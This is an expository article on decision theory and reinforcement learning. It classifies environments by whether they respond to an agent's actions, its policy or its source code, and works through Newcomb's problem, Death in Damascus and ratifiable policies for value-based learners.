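# Environments that depend on an agent's actions, its policy, or its source code

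## The standard model of an agent and its environment

In decision theory and in reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from rewards), an *agent* is anything that takes in information and picks actions, and its *environment* is whatever supplies the information and receives the actions. For a chess program, the environment is the board plus the opponent. In most formal work, the environment responds only to what the agent has done so far. But a good enough predictor can respond to what an agent would do, including in situations that may never come up, and a program that reads its opponent's source code can respond to the text of that code. Such environments produce some of the strangest problems in decision theory, and they are all modifications of the standard model, which is fairly simple.

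### Percepts, actions and histories

In each cycle of interaction, the environment sends the agent a *percept* and the agent replies with an *action*. A percept consists of an observation (what the agent sees) and a reward (a number, where higher is better). The *history* is the sequence of all percepts and actions so far.

For example, suppose an agent faces a lamp and a button. At each step, it observes "on" or "off" and then either presses the button or waits. The lamp starts on. Pressing while the lamp is on earns a reward of 1, after which the lamp stays on with probability 1/2 and otherwise goes off. Waiting while the lamp is on earns nothing and leaves it on. While the lamp is off, neither action earns anything, and the lamp comes back on at the next step.

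A *policy*, written π, is a complete rule for acting. A deterministic policy gives one action after every possible history that ends in a percept, while a randomised policy gives a probability for each action, written π(a | h) for action a after history h. "Press when the lamp is on, wait when it is off" is a deterministic policy. It covers the history in which the agent waited while the lamp was on, even though an agent with this policy never produces that history. What a policy prescribes after such histories makes no difference in the lamp example, but it can determine who gets paid when the environment contains a predictor.

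The environment, written μ, is a function of the same kind facing the other way. It takes a history that ends in an action (or the empty history, at the start) and gives a probability distribution over the next percept. With e for percepts and a for actions, and "~" for a random draw, the first three steps are:

```
e₁ ~ μ( · )                 a₁ ~ π( · | e₁)
e₂ ~ μ( · | e₁a₁)           a₂ ~ π( · | e₁a₁e₂)
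e₃ ~ μ( · | e₁a₁e₂a₂)       a₃ ~ π( · | e₁a₁e₂a₂e₃)
```

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, write out a deterministic version of this scheme, percept first. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, has the agent move first, and nothing of substance hangs on the choice. To get the probability of a particular history, multiply the factors along the way:

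```
P(e₁a₁e₂a₂e₃) = μ(e₁) · π(a₁|e₁) · μ(e₂|e₁a₁) · π(a₂|e₁a₁e₂) · μ(e₃|e₁a₁e₂a₂)
```

In this formula, the agent supplies the π factors and the environment supplies the μ factors. The standard assumption is that no μ factor contains π. Predictors are unusual because modeling them requires putting π in the μ factors.

The model otherwise places few restrictions on the environment. The next percept can depend on the entire history, whereas much of reinforcement learning assumes that it depends only on the current state and the latest action (the Markov property). Hutter in effect treats each complete history as a state, so no state ever occurs twice.

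*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) leaves out rewards and describes a symmetry between agents and environments. Swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Hutter also noticed this symmetry, but he breaks it by adding a reward, arguing that humans will eventually be the environment and will want to dictate what counts as good.

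### Expected total reward

The agent's lifetime is a fixed number m of percepts. The *expected total reward* of a policy is the average of r₁ + … + r_m over all histories of length m, each weighted by its probability under the product formula. Hutter keeps m finite mainly because the total over an infinite lifetime might not exist.

For the lamp, let m = 3 and let the first reward be 0. The policy that presses whenever the lamp is on earns 1 at the second percept. It then has an even chance of finding the lamp still on and earning another 1, so its expected total is 1.5. A randomised policy that presses with probability 1/2 whenever the lamp is on earns 1/2 on average at the second percept. The lamp is then on with probability 3/4, so the policy earns another 3/8 on average, for an expected total of 0.875.

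Expectimax finds a best policy by working backwards. At the last action that can still earn anything, pressing under a lamp that is on earns 1 and waiting earns 0. One step earlier, pressing is worth 1 + 1/2 and waiting is worth 0 + 1, so pressing is again better. Expectimax always finds a best policy that is deterministic, because a random mixture of actions is worth an average of their values, which can't exceed the value of the best action.

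The procedure can work one history at a time only because the history is μ's only input. If the reward after one history could depend on what the policy does after a different one, the two choices could not be made separately, and a randomised policy might do better than any deterministic one.

### One policy, many programs

A policy is a function, a bare pairing of inputs with outputs. A *program* is a particular text that computes it. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, draw this line between the "agent function", which they call entirely abstract, and the agent program that implements it on some machine. Here are two programs for the lamp policy:

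```
def program_1(history):
    observation, reward = history[-1]
    if observation == "on":
        return "press"
    return "wait"

def program_2(history):
    observation, reward = history[-1]
    return {"on": "press", "off": "wait"}[observation]
```

Suppose one program chooses its actions with an "if" statement and another looks them up in a table. If they choose the same action after every history, they have the same policy, and no standard environment can treat them differently. An environment that rewarded only programs containing the word "if" would reward the first but not the second.

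An algorithm is more specific than a function and less specific than a program's text. Quicksort and mergesort are two algorithms for sorting a list, and each can be written as countless different programs. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) describes cases where people can reasonably disagree about whether two programs express the same algorithm. Sameness of function is precisely defined, but *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* notes that it is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function.

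Russell and Subramanian index the agent function by time and treat an agent that is still computing as taking a null action, so a fast program and a slow program for the same calculation can have different agent functions. In the percept-action cycle, by contrast, the environment waits for the agent's next action, so running time does not affect the agent function.

### Two machines and two tapes

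Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. They interact only through two shared tapes. The agent writes its actions on one for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it. Each also has a private work tape that the other cannot access.

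The environment therefore receives information about the agent during the exchange only through the action tape. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) explicitly assume that the agent can affect the environment only through its actions, and that the environment has no other information about the agent. They call this the dualistic model and consider it accurate for an algorithm playing chess, go or a video game.

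The assumption allows an environment to predict the agent's actions from the history. For example, a rock-paper-scissors opponent who studies the last fifty throws and guesses the next one is an ordinary environment, since those throws are all part of the history. Hutter allows for this when he remarks that nothing prevents the environment from learning from the agent. The model excludes knowledge of the agent from any other source, such as its work tape or its program.

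Hutter built the model for AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and repeat a common comparison with a video game player, who watches the screen, pushes buttons and does not suspect that the game is simulating them. The set-up is still in use; *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes AIXI's environment as a Turing machine with the agent's actions on its input tape.

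Real agents are part of the world they act on, which causes at least two problems. The first limits what the agent can learn. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) examines the case where the environment contains a second AIXI. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI itself this way. The true environment is therefore missing from the agent's list of possibilities, and guarantees that assume it is on the list no longer apply. The second problem arises with predictors, because the environment then contains information about the agent. This problem occurs even when the agent understands its situation perfectly.

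### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and restated in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a *Scientific American* column. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the second. The being put the million in the second box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. It left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both or let some random event decide. The agent knows all this and chooses after the being has set the contents.

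| | Being predicted "only the second" | Being predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the percept-action cycle, the first percept e₁ is the sight of the boxes, the action a₁ is the choice, and the next percept e₂ is the money. The second box is already full or empty by the time of e₁, before the environment has read any action, yet its contents nearly always match the action that comes next. The being must have learned about the agent by some route that the two-tape picture lacks. In Nozick's telling, it may have measured the state of people's brains beforehand, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a predictor of an AI system might have the system's source code. They represent the situation with a hidden state s, which the agent cannot see and which is linked to both the action and the percept, so that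 the joint probability is P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a). The standard model has no counterpart to the factor P(a | s), because in that model an action depends on the history and the policy, and nothing hidden in the environment carries information about the action in advance.

However, one could write down an ordinary μ that pays $1,000,000 with probability 0.95 after the agent takes one box, and $1,001,000 with probability 0.05 after it takes both, as if the being filled the box last. Robert Heppe, one of Gardner's readers, took roughly this view and called the problem isomorphic to one in which the human moves first and openly. Nozick replied that anyone who says this must explain why the original case is so much less clear than the substitute. The substitute gives the right odds for an agent that is certain to take one box or certain to take both, but not for an agent that flips a coin.

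### Evidential and causal decision theory

Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent rates each action by how good the outcome is likely to be given that it takes that action. It maximises Σ P(e | a) u(e), where u(e) is the utility of the outcome, its value to the agent. Taking only the second box is strong evidence that the million is there. With a predictor who is right 95% of the time, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates an expected £950,000 for taking one box and £51,000 for taking both.

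Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an action only by what it would cause. The agent maximises Σ P(e | do(a)) u(e), where "do(a)" means that it treats the action as an outside intervention and leaves its beliefs about the hidden state unchanged. The choice cannot change what is in the box, so the expected payoff of taking both boxes is exactly $1,000 higher, whatever probability the agent gives to the million.

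The conflict largely persists even if the predictor is much less accurate. At these stakes, and with utility proportional to money, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Defenders of causal decision theory grant that one-boxers end up richer, but they reply that the problem rewards irrationality (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*).

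Causal decision theorists also have cases where evidential decision theory seems to give bad advice. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts attracted to cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but it is evidence of already having the parasite, so an evidential agent won't do it. This seems to justify the complaint that such an agent seeks good news rather than good outcomes, though it doesn't settle what to do in Newcomb's problem.

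Opinion has stayed divided. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. But in a 2009 survey, more philosophers favoured both boxes (31.4%) than one (21.3%).

In the standard model, the two theories always give the same result. They differ only in whether they use P(s | a) or P(s) for the hidden state, and these probabilities are equal because no hidden state carries information about the coming action.

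## Three grades of dependence, defined and separated

One way to fit a predictor into the standard model is to use a hidden state that contains information about the agent's upcoming action. A more direct way is to give the environment a description of the agent as an extra input. The description can be the agent's policy or the program that computes it, and the choice matters because many programs can compute the same policy.

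### What the environment takes as input

Let h be the history so far, ending in an action (or empty, at the start), and let e be the next percept. Let π be the agent's policy and p its program. The three grades are:

```
action-dependent     μ(e | h)
policy-dependent     μ(e | π, h)
code-dependent       μ(e | p, h)
```

In an *action-dependent* environment, the standard kind, the next percept depends only on the history, including the latest action. In a *policy-dependent* environment, the next percept may also depend on the agent's whole policy, including what the policy prescribes after histories that never occur. In a *code-dependent* environment, the next percept may depend on the agent's program, so the environment can respond differently to two programs with the same policy.

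The probability of a history is still a product of the environment's factors and the agent's factors. In a policy-dependent environment, the product begins like this:

```
P(e₁a₁e₂) = μ(e₁ | π) · π(a₁ | e₁) · μ(e₂ | π, e₁a₁)
```

The policy now appears in every factor, including μ(e₁ | π), so the environment can respond to the agent before the agent acts, as the being in Newcomb's problem does when it fills the second box.

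Each grade contains the one before it. An action-dependent environment is a policy-dependent one that depends on π only through the agent's actions. A policy-dependent environment is a code-dependent one that depends on p only through the policy p computes. This second inclusion covers only policies that some program computes. If histories can grow without limit, most policies have no program, because there are more infinite tables of responses than finite programs. We therefore classify an environment by the weakest grade that fits it.

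The presence of other agents doesn't by itself raise the grade. In a game with several players, each player's environment consists of the rules and the other players. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) contains a short proof that this environment does not depend on the player's own strategy π. The probability that a player sees a given percept next is the probability of the player's history with that percept divided by the probability of the history without it. Both are sums over everything the other players might have seen and done, and both contain the same factors π(a | h), one for each action the player has taken so far. These factors cancel, leaving only the rules and the other players' strategies. The argument would fail if another player had chosen a strategy after inspecting π, because that strategy would then depend on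 π.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts environments that respond to an agent's realised actions with environments that respond to its policy. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose driving style human drivers anticipate. Whether this example needs the stronger grade, dependence on policy, depends on where the history starts. If drivers cut in front of a cautious car because they have watched it for a month, and the history includes that month, their behaviour depends only on the car's past actions. But they may instead have read about the car or dealt with others of the same type, as Bell, Linsefors and colleagues suggest in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. That evidence lies outside the car's own history, so the model needs the policy as an input.

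### Why list both the policy and the history?

Alexander and colleagues use the name "extended environment" for a deterministic version of the policy-dependent grade, in which μ takes a policy and a history and returns a single percept. They point out that the history is a redundant input. If neither the policy nor the environment uses chance, π determines the first percept, π and that percept determine the first action, and so on, so the history can be reconstructed from π and the number of steps. They keep the history as an input because it fits the intuitive picture and makes the similarity to ordinary environments clear.

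When chance is involved, the history contains information that the policy doesn't. In the lamp example, no policy determines whether the lamp stays on after a press.

Listing both inputs is also useful even when nothing is random, because μ(e | π, h) has a value when h contains an action that π never takes. Bell and colleagues explicitly define transitions and rewards even for actions to which the policy gives probability zero. In Newcomb's problem, one such value is the $1,001,000 for taking both boxes when the being has correctly read a policy of taking only the second. The causal decision theorist argues by comparing values like this one with the policy held fixed, and a list of what each policy receives would omit them.

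In Bell and colleagues' *Newcomblike decision process*, the next state and the reward depend on the current state, the action and the policy, which may be randomised. The policy depends only on the current state, so the environment can respond to what the agent would do in another state but not to what it would do after an arbitrary alternative past. Alexander and colleagues allow arbitrary alternative pasts, but their formal definition excludes chance. The form μ(e | π, h) allows both arbitrary alternative pasts and chance.

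### Policies that no action-dependent environment can separate

Suppose that two policies, π and π′, agree on every history that either can reach in some action-dependent environment μ. Then μ cannot separate them, meaning that every history has the same probability under both. The proof goes one step at a time:

1. The first percept has probability μ(e₁) under both policies.
2. Take any history h that ends in a percept and has the same probability under both. If that probability is zero, every continuation of h also has probability zero under both.
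3. If it is positive, h is reachable, so π(a | h) = π′(a | h) for every action a. The next percept then has probability μ(e | ha), which contains neither policy. So the longer history hae also has the same probability under both.

Since the histories have equal probabilities, the expected total rewards are equal too.

The test is exact. If two policies, π and π′, differ on some history that one of them could produce, let h be the shortest such history. Both policies could produce h, because they agree at every earlier step of it. Consider an environment that presents the percepts of h in order, whatever the agent does, and then gives an extra reward of 1 if the agent has taken the actions in h and next takes a particular action to which π and π′ assign different probabilities. This environment is action-dependent, and the two policies have different expected total rewards in it.

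A policy-dependent environment can separate policies even when they differ only on a history that neither could produce. Alexander and colleagues prove this with a small example. There is one observation, o, and there are two actions, a and b. Before the first percept, the environment works out what the agent would do after this history:

```
(reward 0, o),  b,  (reward 0, o)
```

The first percept carries a reward of 1 if the agent would do a, and 0 otherwise. All later rewards are 0. One agent always does a. Another does a after every history except the one above, where it does b. Neither agent starts with b, so neither can produce that history in any environment.

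| | Always a | a, with one exception |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the impossible history | a | b |
| First percept | (1, o) | (0, o) |
| Actions actually taken | a, a, a, … | a, a, a, … |
| Total reward | 1 | 0 |

The two agents perform the same actions forever, but one of them is rewarded for how it would choose in a situation it will never face. The example works only if a policy includes responses to histories that the agent's own actions rule out. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, define policies without such responses. They represent a policy as a "transducer", which gives a probability for each output and then, for each input and each output that had positive probability, a new transducer for the remaining steps. They want to capture only behaviour that an outsider could observe, so the two agents in the table have the same transducer. Defining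 an environment like this one therefore requires specifying more about an agent than an outside observer could learn by interacting with it.

The example also matters for measuring intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring an agent by its average total reward over action-dependent environments, with more weight on simpler ones. By the proof above, both agents in the table must get the same score. Alexander and colleagues average over policy-dependent environments instead, and show that the resulting scores can differ. Their proof uses a contrived measure of simplicity that puts almost all the weight on the environment just described, so it doesn't show how much the scores would differ under a natural measure.

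### Programs that no policy-dependent environment can separate

Two programs are *behaviourally equal* if they compute the same policy on all histories, reachable or not. No policy-dependent environment can separate them. If p and q both compute π, then for both programs the environment's factor is μ(e | π, h) and the agent's factor is π(a | h), so every product of these factors is the same.

A code-dependent environment can easily treat the two lamp programs differently. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 at the first percept to any program shorter than 120 characters, and no other rewards. The program with the "if" statement has about 130 characters and the one with the lookup table has about 115, so only the lookup program gets the reward, even though they share a policy. Adding a comment to a program lengthens it without changing any action, so every policy with a program short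 enough to earn the reward also has programs that are too long.

The environment becomes policy-dependent if it instead gives a reward of 1 whenever *any* program shorter than 120 characters computes the agent's policy. Both lamp programs then get this reward, as would a thousand-line program for the same policy. With no limit on the length of histories, nobody could build this environment, because whether two programs compute the same function is undecidable. It would still count as policy-dependent, since the grades classify what the percepts depend on, not how hard they are to compute.

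An environment's grade of dependence is separate from whether it has access to the agent's code. A computer can't take in an infinite table of responses, so in practice it has to receive a policy as a program. Alexander and colleagues call an extended environment *computable* if a program can calculate its percepts from the agent's code and the history, and the result is the same for every program that implements the same policy. Their computable environments are therefore policy-dependent, even though they receive code. A simple way to meet the second condition is to run the agent's program on a hypothetical history and use only the resulting action.

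Bell and colleagues describe a similar approach for randomised agents. Extracting exact action probabilities from source code may be infeasible, but an environment can always estimate them by running the code repeatedly. An environment that uses only the actions sampled from these runs depends on the program only through its policy.

One example in Alexander and colleagues shows how easily an environment can fall outside this grade. Many learning programs have a *learning rate*, a number that sets how strongly new experience changes their estimates. The environment makes a copy of the agent with half the learning rate. It pays 1 when the agent's latest action matches what the copy would have done after the same history, and −1 otherwise. Suppose two programs learn in exactly the same way. The first reads its rate, 0.2, from a setting. The second has 0.2 written into its learning rule, along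 with a setting that it never uses. If the environment finds and halves the setting, the first program's copy learns more slowly and sometimes acts differently, so the first program sometimes gets −1. The second program's copy acts exactly as before, so the second program always gets 1. On this reading, the environment is code-dependent and violates the paper's own requirement. Alexander and colleagues say they are deliberately vague about what changing an agent's learning rate means, but the environment's grade depends on it.

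Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also consider environments that can both read and write the agent's program. They note that the agent's mortality then becomes an issue, since the environment may overwrite the agent with something else. The notation μ(e | p, h) assumes that one program runs throughout, so it would have to be extended to record which program is running at each step.

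### Yudkowsky's problem classes

Decision theorists drew these distinctions for their own reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* outlines a theory in which an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it implements, wherever that computation runs. He claims that the theory succeeds on problems where the agent's algorithm affects the payoff only through the type of decision it makes.

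Yudkowsky then named two classes of problem. In an *action-determined* problem, the mechanism that produces the outcome depends on the agent only through actions it has already taken. In a *decision-determined* problem, the mechanism may also depend on what sort of choice the agent makes at a given decision, before the agent has made it. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because its mechanism uses the agent's choice both to fill the box and to hand over the money. Yudkowsky argues that no agent can systematically outperform a causal decision theorist on action-determined problems, and that no agent can systematically outperform one that picks the type of decision with the best expected outcome on decision-determined problems.

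He defines both classes by the mechanism because records of past outcomes can mislead. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was sick for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was sick for a month. The outcome seems to depend only on the choice of vaccine. But perhaps people with a certain gene, none of whom has taken vaccine B, would be sick for only a day after it. The mechanism then depends on the gene, although no record shows it.

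Action-determined problems correspond closely to action-dependent environments, but decision-determined problems are a narrower class than policy-dependent environments, for two reasons. Yudkowsky allows the mechanism to refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point, which excludes the environment that rewards a response to an impossible history. He also treats a coin flip as part of the algorithm, so he concludes that Nozick's version, which penalizes random choices, is not decision-determined. But if a policy can include probabilities, an agent that flips a coin has a different policy from one that always takes the second box, so Nozick's version is policy-dependent.

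A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* proposed a harder case. An agent must submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against programs that run timeless decision theory and can see its source code. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. In the commenter's analysis, the opponents cooperate whichever program is submitted, because they give equal odds to meeting a program like themselves and expect 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. A submitted program that follows causal decision theory defects and gets 6, while one that follows timeless decision theory cooperates and gets 5. Timeless decision theory therefore seems to recommend submitting a program that follows causal decision theory.

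Yudkowsky replied that the case falls outside the class he had in mind. The opponents respond to how the submitted program's decision depends on theirs, so different algorithms face different payoff tables. The game could still belong to either of two grades. If the dependence consists of what the program would do on learning each possible move by its opponent, then it is part of the program's policy. If it consists of how the program reasons to a single move, two programs with the same policy could differ in it, so the game is code-dependent.

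### Four types of hypothesis

Alex Appel and Vanessa Kosoy drew a related distinction when they asked what mathematical form an agent's hypothesis about the world should take. In their framework, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can contain a set of probability distributions, and a policy is judged by the worst of them, but the classification also makes sense with ordinary probabilities. A hypothesis can be *first-person*, leaving a place for the agent's actions, or *third-person*, describing a world that includes the agent as one part among others. It can also be *static*, covering all of time at once, or *dynamic*, proceeding step by step.

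| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person | Beliefs about the complete history of the world | Beliefs about the starting state, and about which state follows each state |
| First-person | For each policy, beliefs about the resulting history of actions and observations | Beliefs about the starting state, and about which observation and state follow each state and action |

The first-person static type takes a policy as its input, so it can express policy-dependence directly. Appel and Kosoy use deterministic policies here, which leaves out environments that respond to probabilities. The first-person dynamic type takes an action as its input at each step, like the standard model, but it can also express policy-dependence if the state can contain the policy.

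What a hypothesis can express therefore depends on what its states contain. If each state is an ordinary environment that responds to actions, the agent has only *causal* influence, and Newcomb's problem can't arise. If each state is a policy together with a history consistent with it, results can depend on the policy in any way, a case Appel and Kosoy call *acausal*. In the *pseudocausal* case, which lies between these two, each state is a history with no policy attached, and the agent's actions can rule out some of the histories.

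None of the four types has a place for the agent's program. A third-person hypothesis could include the program's text as one more fact about the world. But Appel and Kosoy turn such a hypothesis into a first-person one by updating it on the fact that the agent follows a certain policy. Two programs with the same policy are equally consistent with that fact, so the agent remains uncertain which one it is running.

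## Environments that respond to how likely each action is

Two agents can take the same action today even though one always takes it and the other flipped a coin. A policy-dependent environment can respond to the difference. The Newcomblike decision process of Bell and colleagues covers such cases by adding the policy π, with its probabilities, to the inputs of a Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning:

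```
next state:  T(s, a, π)
reward:      R(s, a, s′, π)
```

Both can also involve chance. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Most examples below have one state, two actions and one decision, so a policy is a single number p.

### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes only the second box. Bell and colleagues shrink the prizes to 10 for the second box, if it is full, and 5 for the first. The second box is full with probability p, as if the predictor had run the agent's policy once in advance and acted on the result. The expected payoffs are:

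```
take only the second box:   10p
take both boxes:            5(1 − p) + 15p = 5 + 10p
```

Taking both pays 5 more at every p. But the value of a policy is the average of these two payoffs, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

```
V(p) = p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p
```

The best policy is therefore p = 1, with a value of 10, and always taking both boxes is the worst, with a value of 5. The two calculations don't conflict. Comparing the actions holds p fixed, while comparing the policies lets p vary, and raising p by 0.1 adds 1 to what each action pays. (Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process is enough for the more common versions, in which the agent can't randomise unpredictably.)

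The philosophers Gibbard and Harper introduced *Death in Damascus* in 1976. Death will come for the agent tomorrow, in whichever city he predicts the agent will be. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If the agent stays with probability p, and Death goes to Damascus with the same probability, staying pays 10(1 − p) on average and fleeing pays 10p. The value of the policy is:

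```
V(p) = p · 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) · 10p = 20p(1 − p)
```

Either certain choice is worth 0. Flipping a fair coin is worth 5, and no other policy does as well.

### What the dependence on probabilities breaks

In Death in Damascus, unlike in an ordinary environment, no deterministic policy is optimal. The value of a randomized policy is still the average of the actions' rewards, weighted by their probabilities, but changing those probabilities also changes the rewards.

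The *Bellman optimality equation* also fails. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the value of a state under a best policy equals the value of the best action there:

```
V*(s) = max over a of E[ reward + γ V*(next state) ]
```

Many planning and learning algorithms work by solving this equation. In Newcomb's problem, the best policy has a value of 10, but the right-hand side is 15, because taking both boxes pays 15 when p is held at 1. Normally such a mismatch means that the agent could gain by switching to the better action, but here an agent that switches permanently to taking both boxes ends up with 5.

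Unlike ordinary Markov decision processes, these environments may also have no single policy that is best from every starting state. Suppose that pressing a button in state Y gives a small reward, but that the rewards in state X are much higher for agents that would be unlikely to press it. An agent that nearly always starts in X should have a policy of not pressing the button in Y, while one that always starts in Y should press it.

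### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate the future reward Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s, update these estimates from experience, and use them to choose actions. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries another. A *softmax* learner gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where the temperature β controls how random its choices are. As β falls to 0, the learner comes closer to always taking the action with the highest estimate.

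A value-based learner in Newcomb's problem estimates the reward for each action under roughly its current policy. It finds that taking both boxes is better by 5, so it lowers p, its probability of taking only the opaque box. That box is then full less often, but taking both is still better by 5, so p keeps falling.

A policy where this process can stop is *ratifiable*, meaning that it uses only actions that are best given that the agent follows this policy. Let q_π(a | s) be the true expected future reward from taking action a in state s and then following π, in the environment that π produces. Then π is ratifiable if, in every state s, every action it gives positive probability maximises q_π(a | s).

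The idea comes from Richard Jeffrey, who advised choosing what would be best for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen". Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, reports continuing disagreement over whether rational agents should always follow this advice, and does not think so himself. The examples suggest why one might hesitate:

| Problem | Ratifiable policies, with values | Best policy, with value |
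|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | always take both: 5 | always take one: 10 |
| Death in Damascus | stay with probability 1/2: 5 | the same |
| Coordination game | always a: 2; always b: 1; a with probability 1/3: 2/3 | always a: 2 |

In the coordination game, the agent plays against an opponent who draws an action from the agent's own policy. They get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if their actions differ.

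Bell and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if a learner's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often, provided two conditions hold. The probability of taking an action whose estimated value is clearly below the best must go to zero, and if the policy converges, the estimates must converge to the true values for the limiting policy. To see why, suppose that some action is worse than the best one by an amount δ under the limiting policy. Eventually the estimated gap must be at least δ/2, so the probability of taking that action goes to zero and the limiting policy doesn't use it.

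The second condition holds for Q-learning and other standard methods if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and its learning rates shrink suitably. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that stops trying to take both boxes never finds out that doing so earns more, so it can settle on taking one box and earn 10. Without assuming endless exploration, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the actions a limiting policy uses are equally good, a condition that every deterministic policy meets.

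Theorem 3 guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists if T and R are continuous in the policy. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any policy π and freeze the environment as it responds to π. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process. Its set of best policies, Φ(π), is not empty, and mixing two of its members gives another member.
2. Because T and R are continuous, Φ(π) can't jump: if policies πₙ approach π, and members of Φ(πₙ) approach some policy λ, then λ belongs to Φ(π).
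3. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a policy π that belongs to its own Φ(π). This policy is best in the environment it produces, so it is ratifiable.

John Nash's proof that games have equilibria can take the same form.

### Learners that never settle

A learner may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to flip a fair coin, but an ε-greedy learner always strongly favours one city, so its policy can't converge. Even if it spends half its days in each city over the long run, Death responds to its policy on each day, which is lopsided. With ε = 0.01, the learner earns about 0.2 a day, while a fair coin would earn it 5.

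Softmax learners can mix evenly between actions, but they can still fail to converge. Bell and colleagues show this with the *Repellor Problem*, which has three actions and only one ratifiable policy, giving each action a probability of 1/3. Each action's reward includes the current probability of the next action in a cycle. When all three probabilities are above 1/4, it also includes a bonus proportional to the action's own probability. Close to the even mixture, if the most likely action's probability exceeds the least likely action's by g, its reward is at least 3g higher. The learner then favours it further and drifts away from the even mixture. It can't converge to any other policy either, because no other policy is ratifiable. Theorem 6 shows that a softmax learner almost surely never converges if its temperature falls to 0, it keeps exploring, and it uses the same learning rate for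 every action.

The simulation results were more mixed. In *Asymmetric Death in Damascus*, dying in Aleppo is worth 5. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Bell and colleagues ran at least 20,000 simulations for each of many values of α, with the temperature after n steps set to n^−α. Softmax learners converged reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough.

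In *loss-averse rock-paper-scissors*, the opponent chooses each action with the same probability as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Softmax learners are conjectured never to converge in this game, even if their temperature is lowered slowly, but this has not been proved. Five simulated softmax runs were consistent with the conjecture. Five ε-greedy runs cycled among the actions, with each cycle longer than the last.

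A learner can do better in this game by never settling than by settling on the only ratifiable policy, which is to mix evenly. Wins and losses are equally likely against an opponent with the same policy, so any policy is worth −4.5 times the probability that the round is not a draw. Mixing evenly makes draws as rare as possible and is worth −3, the worst value available. Always playing rock guarantees a draw and is worth 0, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper would win. An ε-greedy learner that cycles with ε = 0.01 loses only about 0.09 a round.

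These learners go wrong because they assign values to actions while the environment responds to policies. Bell and colleagues mention that an agent could instead learn the value of each whole policy, which in Newcomb's problem would mean learning 5 + 5p directly, but they consider it unclear how practical this would be. Aryal and colleagues instead test infra-Bayesian agents on Newcomb's problem. These agents judge each policy by its worst case.

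### Why continuity matters

If T and R are continuous in the policy, a best policy exists as well as a ratifiable one. The best policy exists because a continuous function on the closed and bounded set of policies reaches its maximum. A variant of Newcomb's problem in Halpern's paper shows that without continuity, neither has to exist. A predictor puts $1,000 in either a red box or a blue box, and the agent picks one. The predictor puts the money in the blue box if he expects the agent to pick red, and in the red box if he expects the agent to pick blue or to randomise.

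Let p be the probability of picking red, and assume that the predictor is never wrong about the policy. If p is below 1, the money is in the red box and the policy is worth $1,000 × p. If p = 1, the money is in the blue box and the policy is worth nothing. No policy is best, because any p below 1 can be improved by moving it closer to 1, but p = 1 is worth nothing. No policy is ratifiable either, because red is the better action whenever p is below 1 and blue is better at p = 1.

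Bell and colleagues doubt that real predictors can respond so sharply, because a predictor that estimates the probabilities by running the agent's code gets only a sample of actions. If a result depends on a fixed number of independent samples, its probability varies continuously with p.

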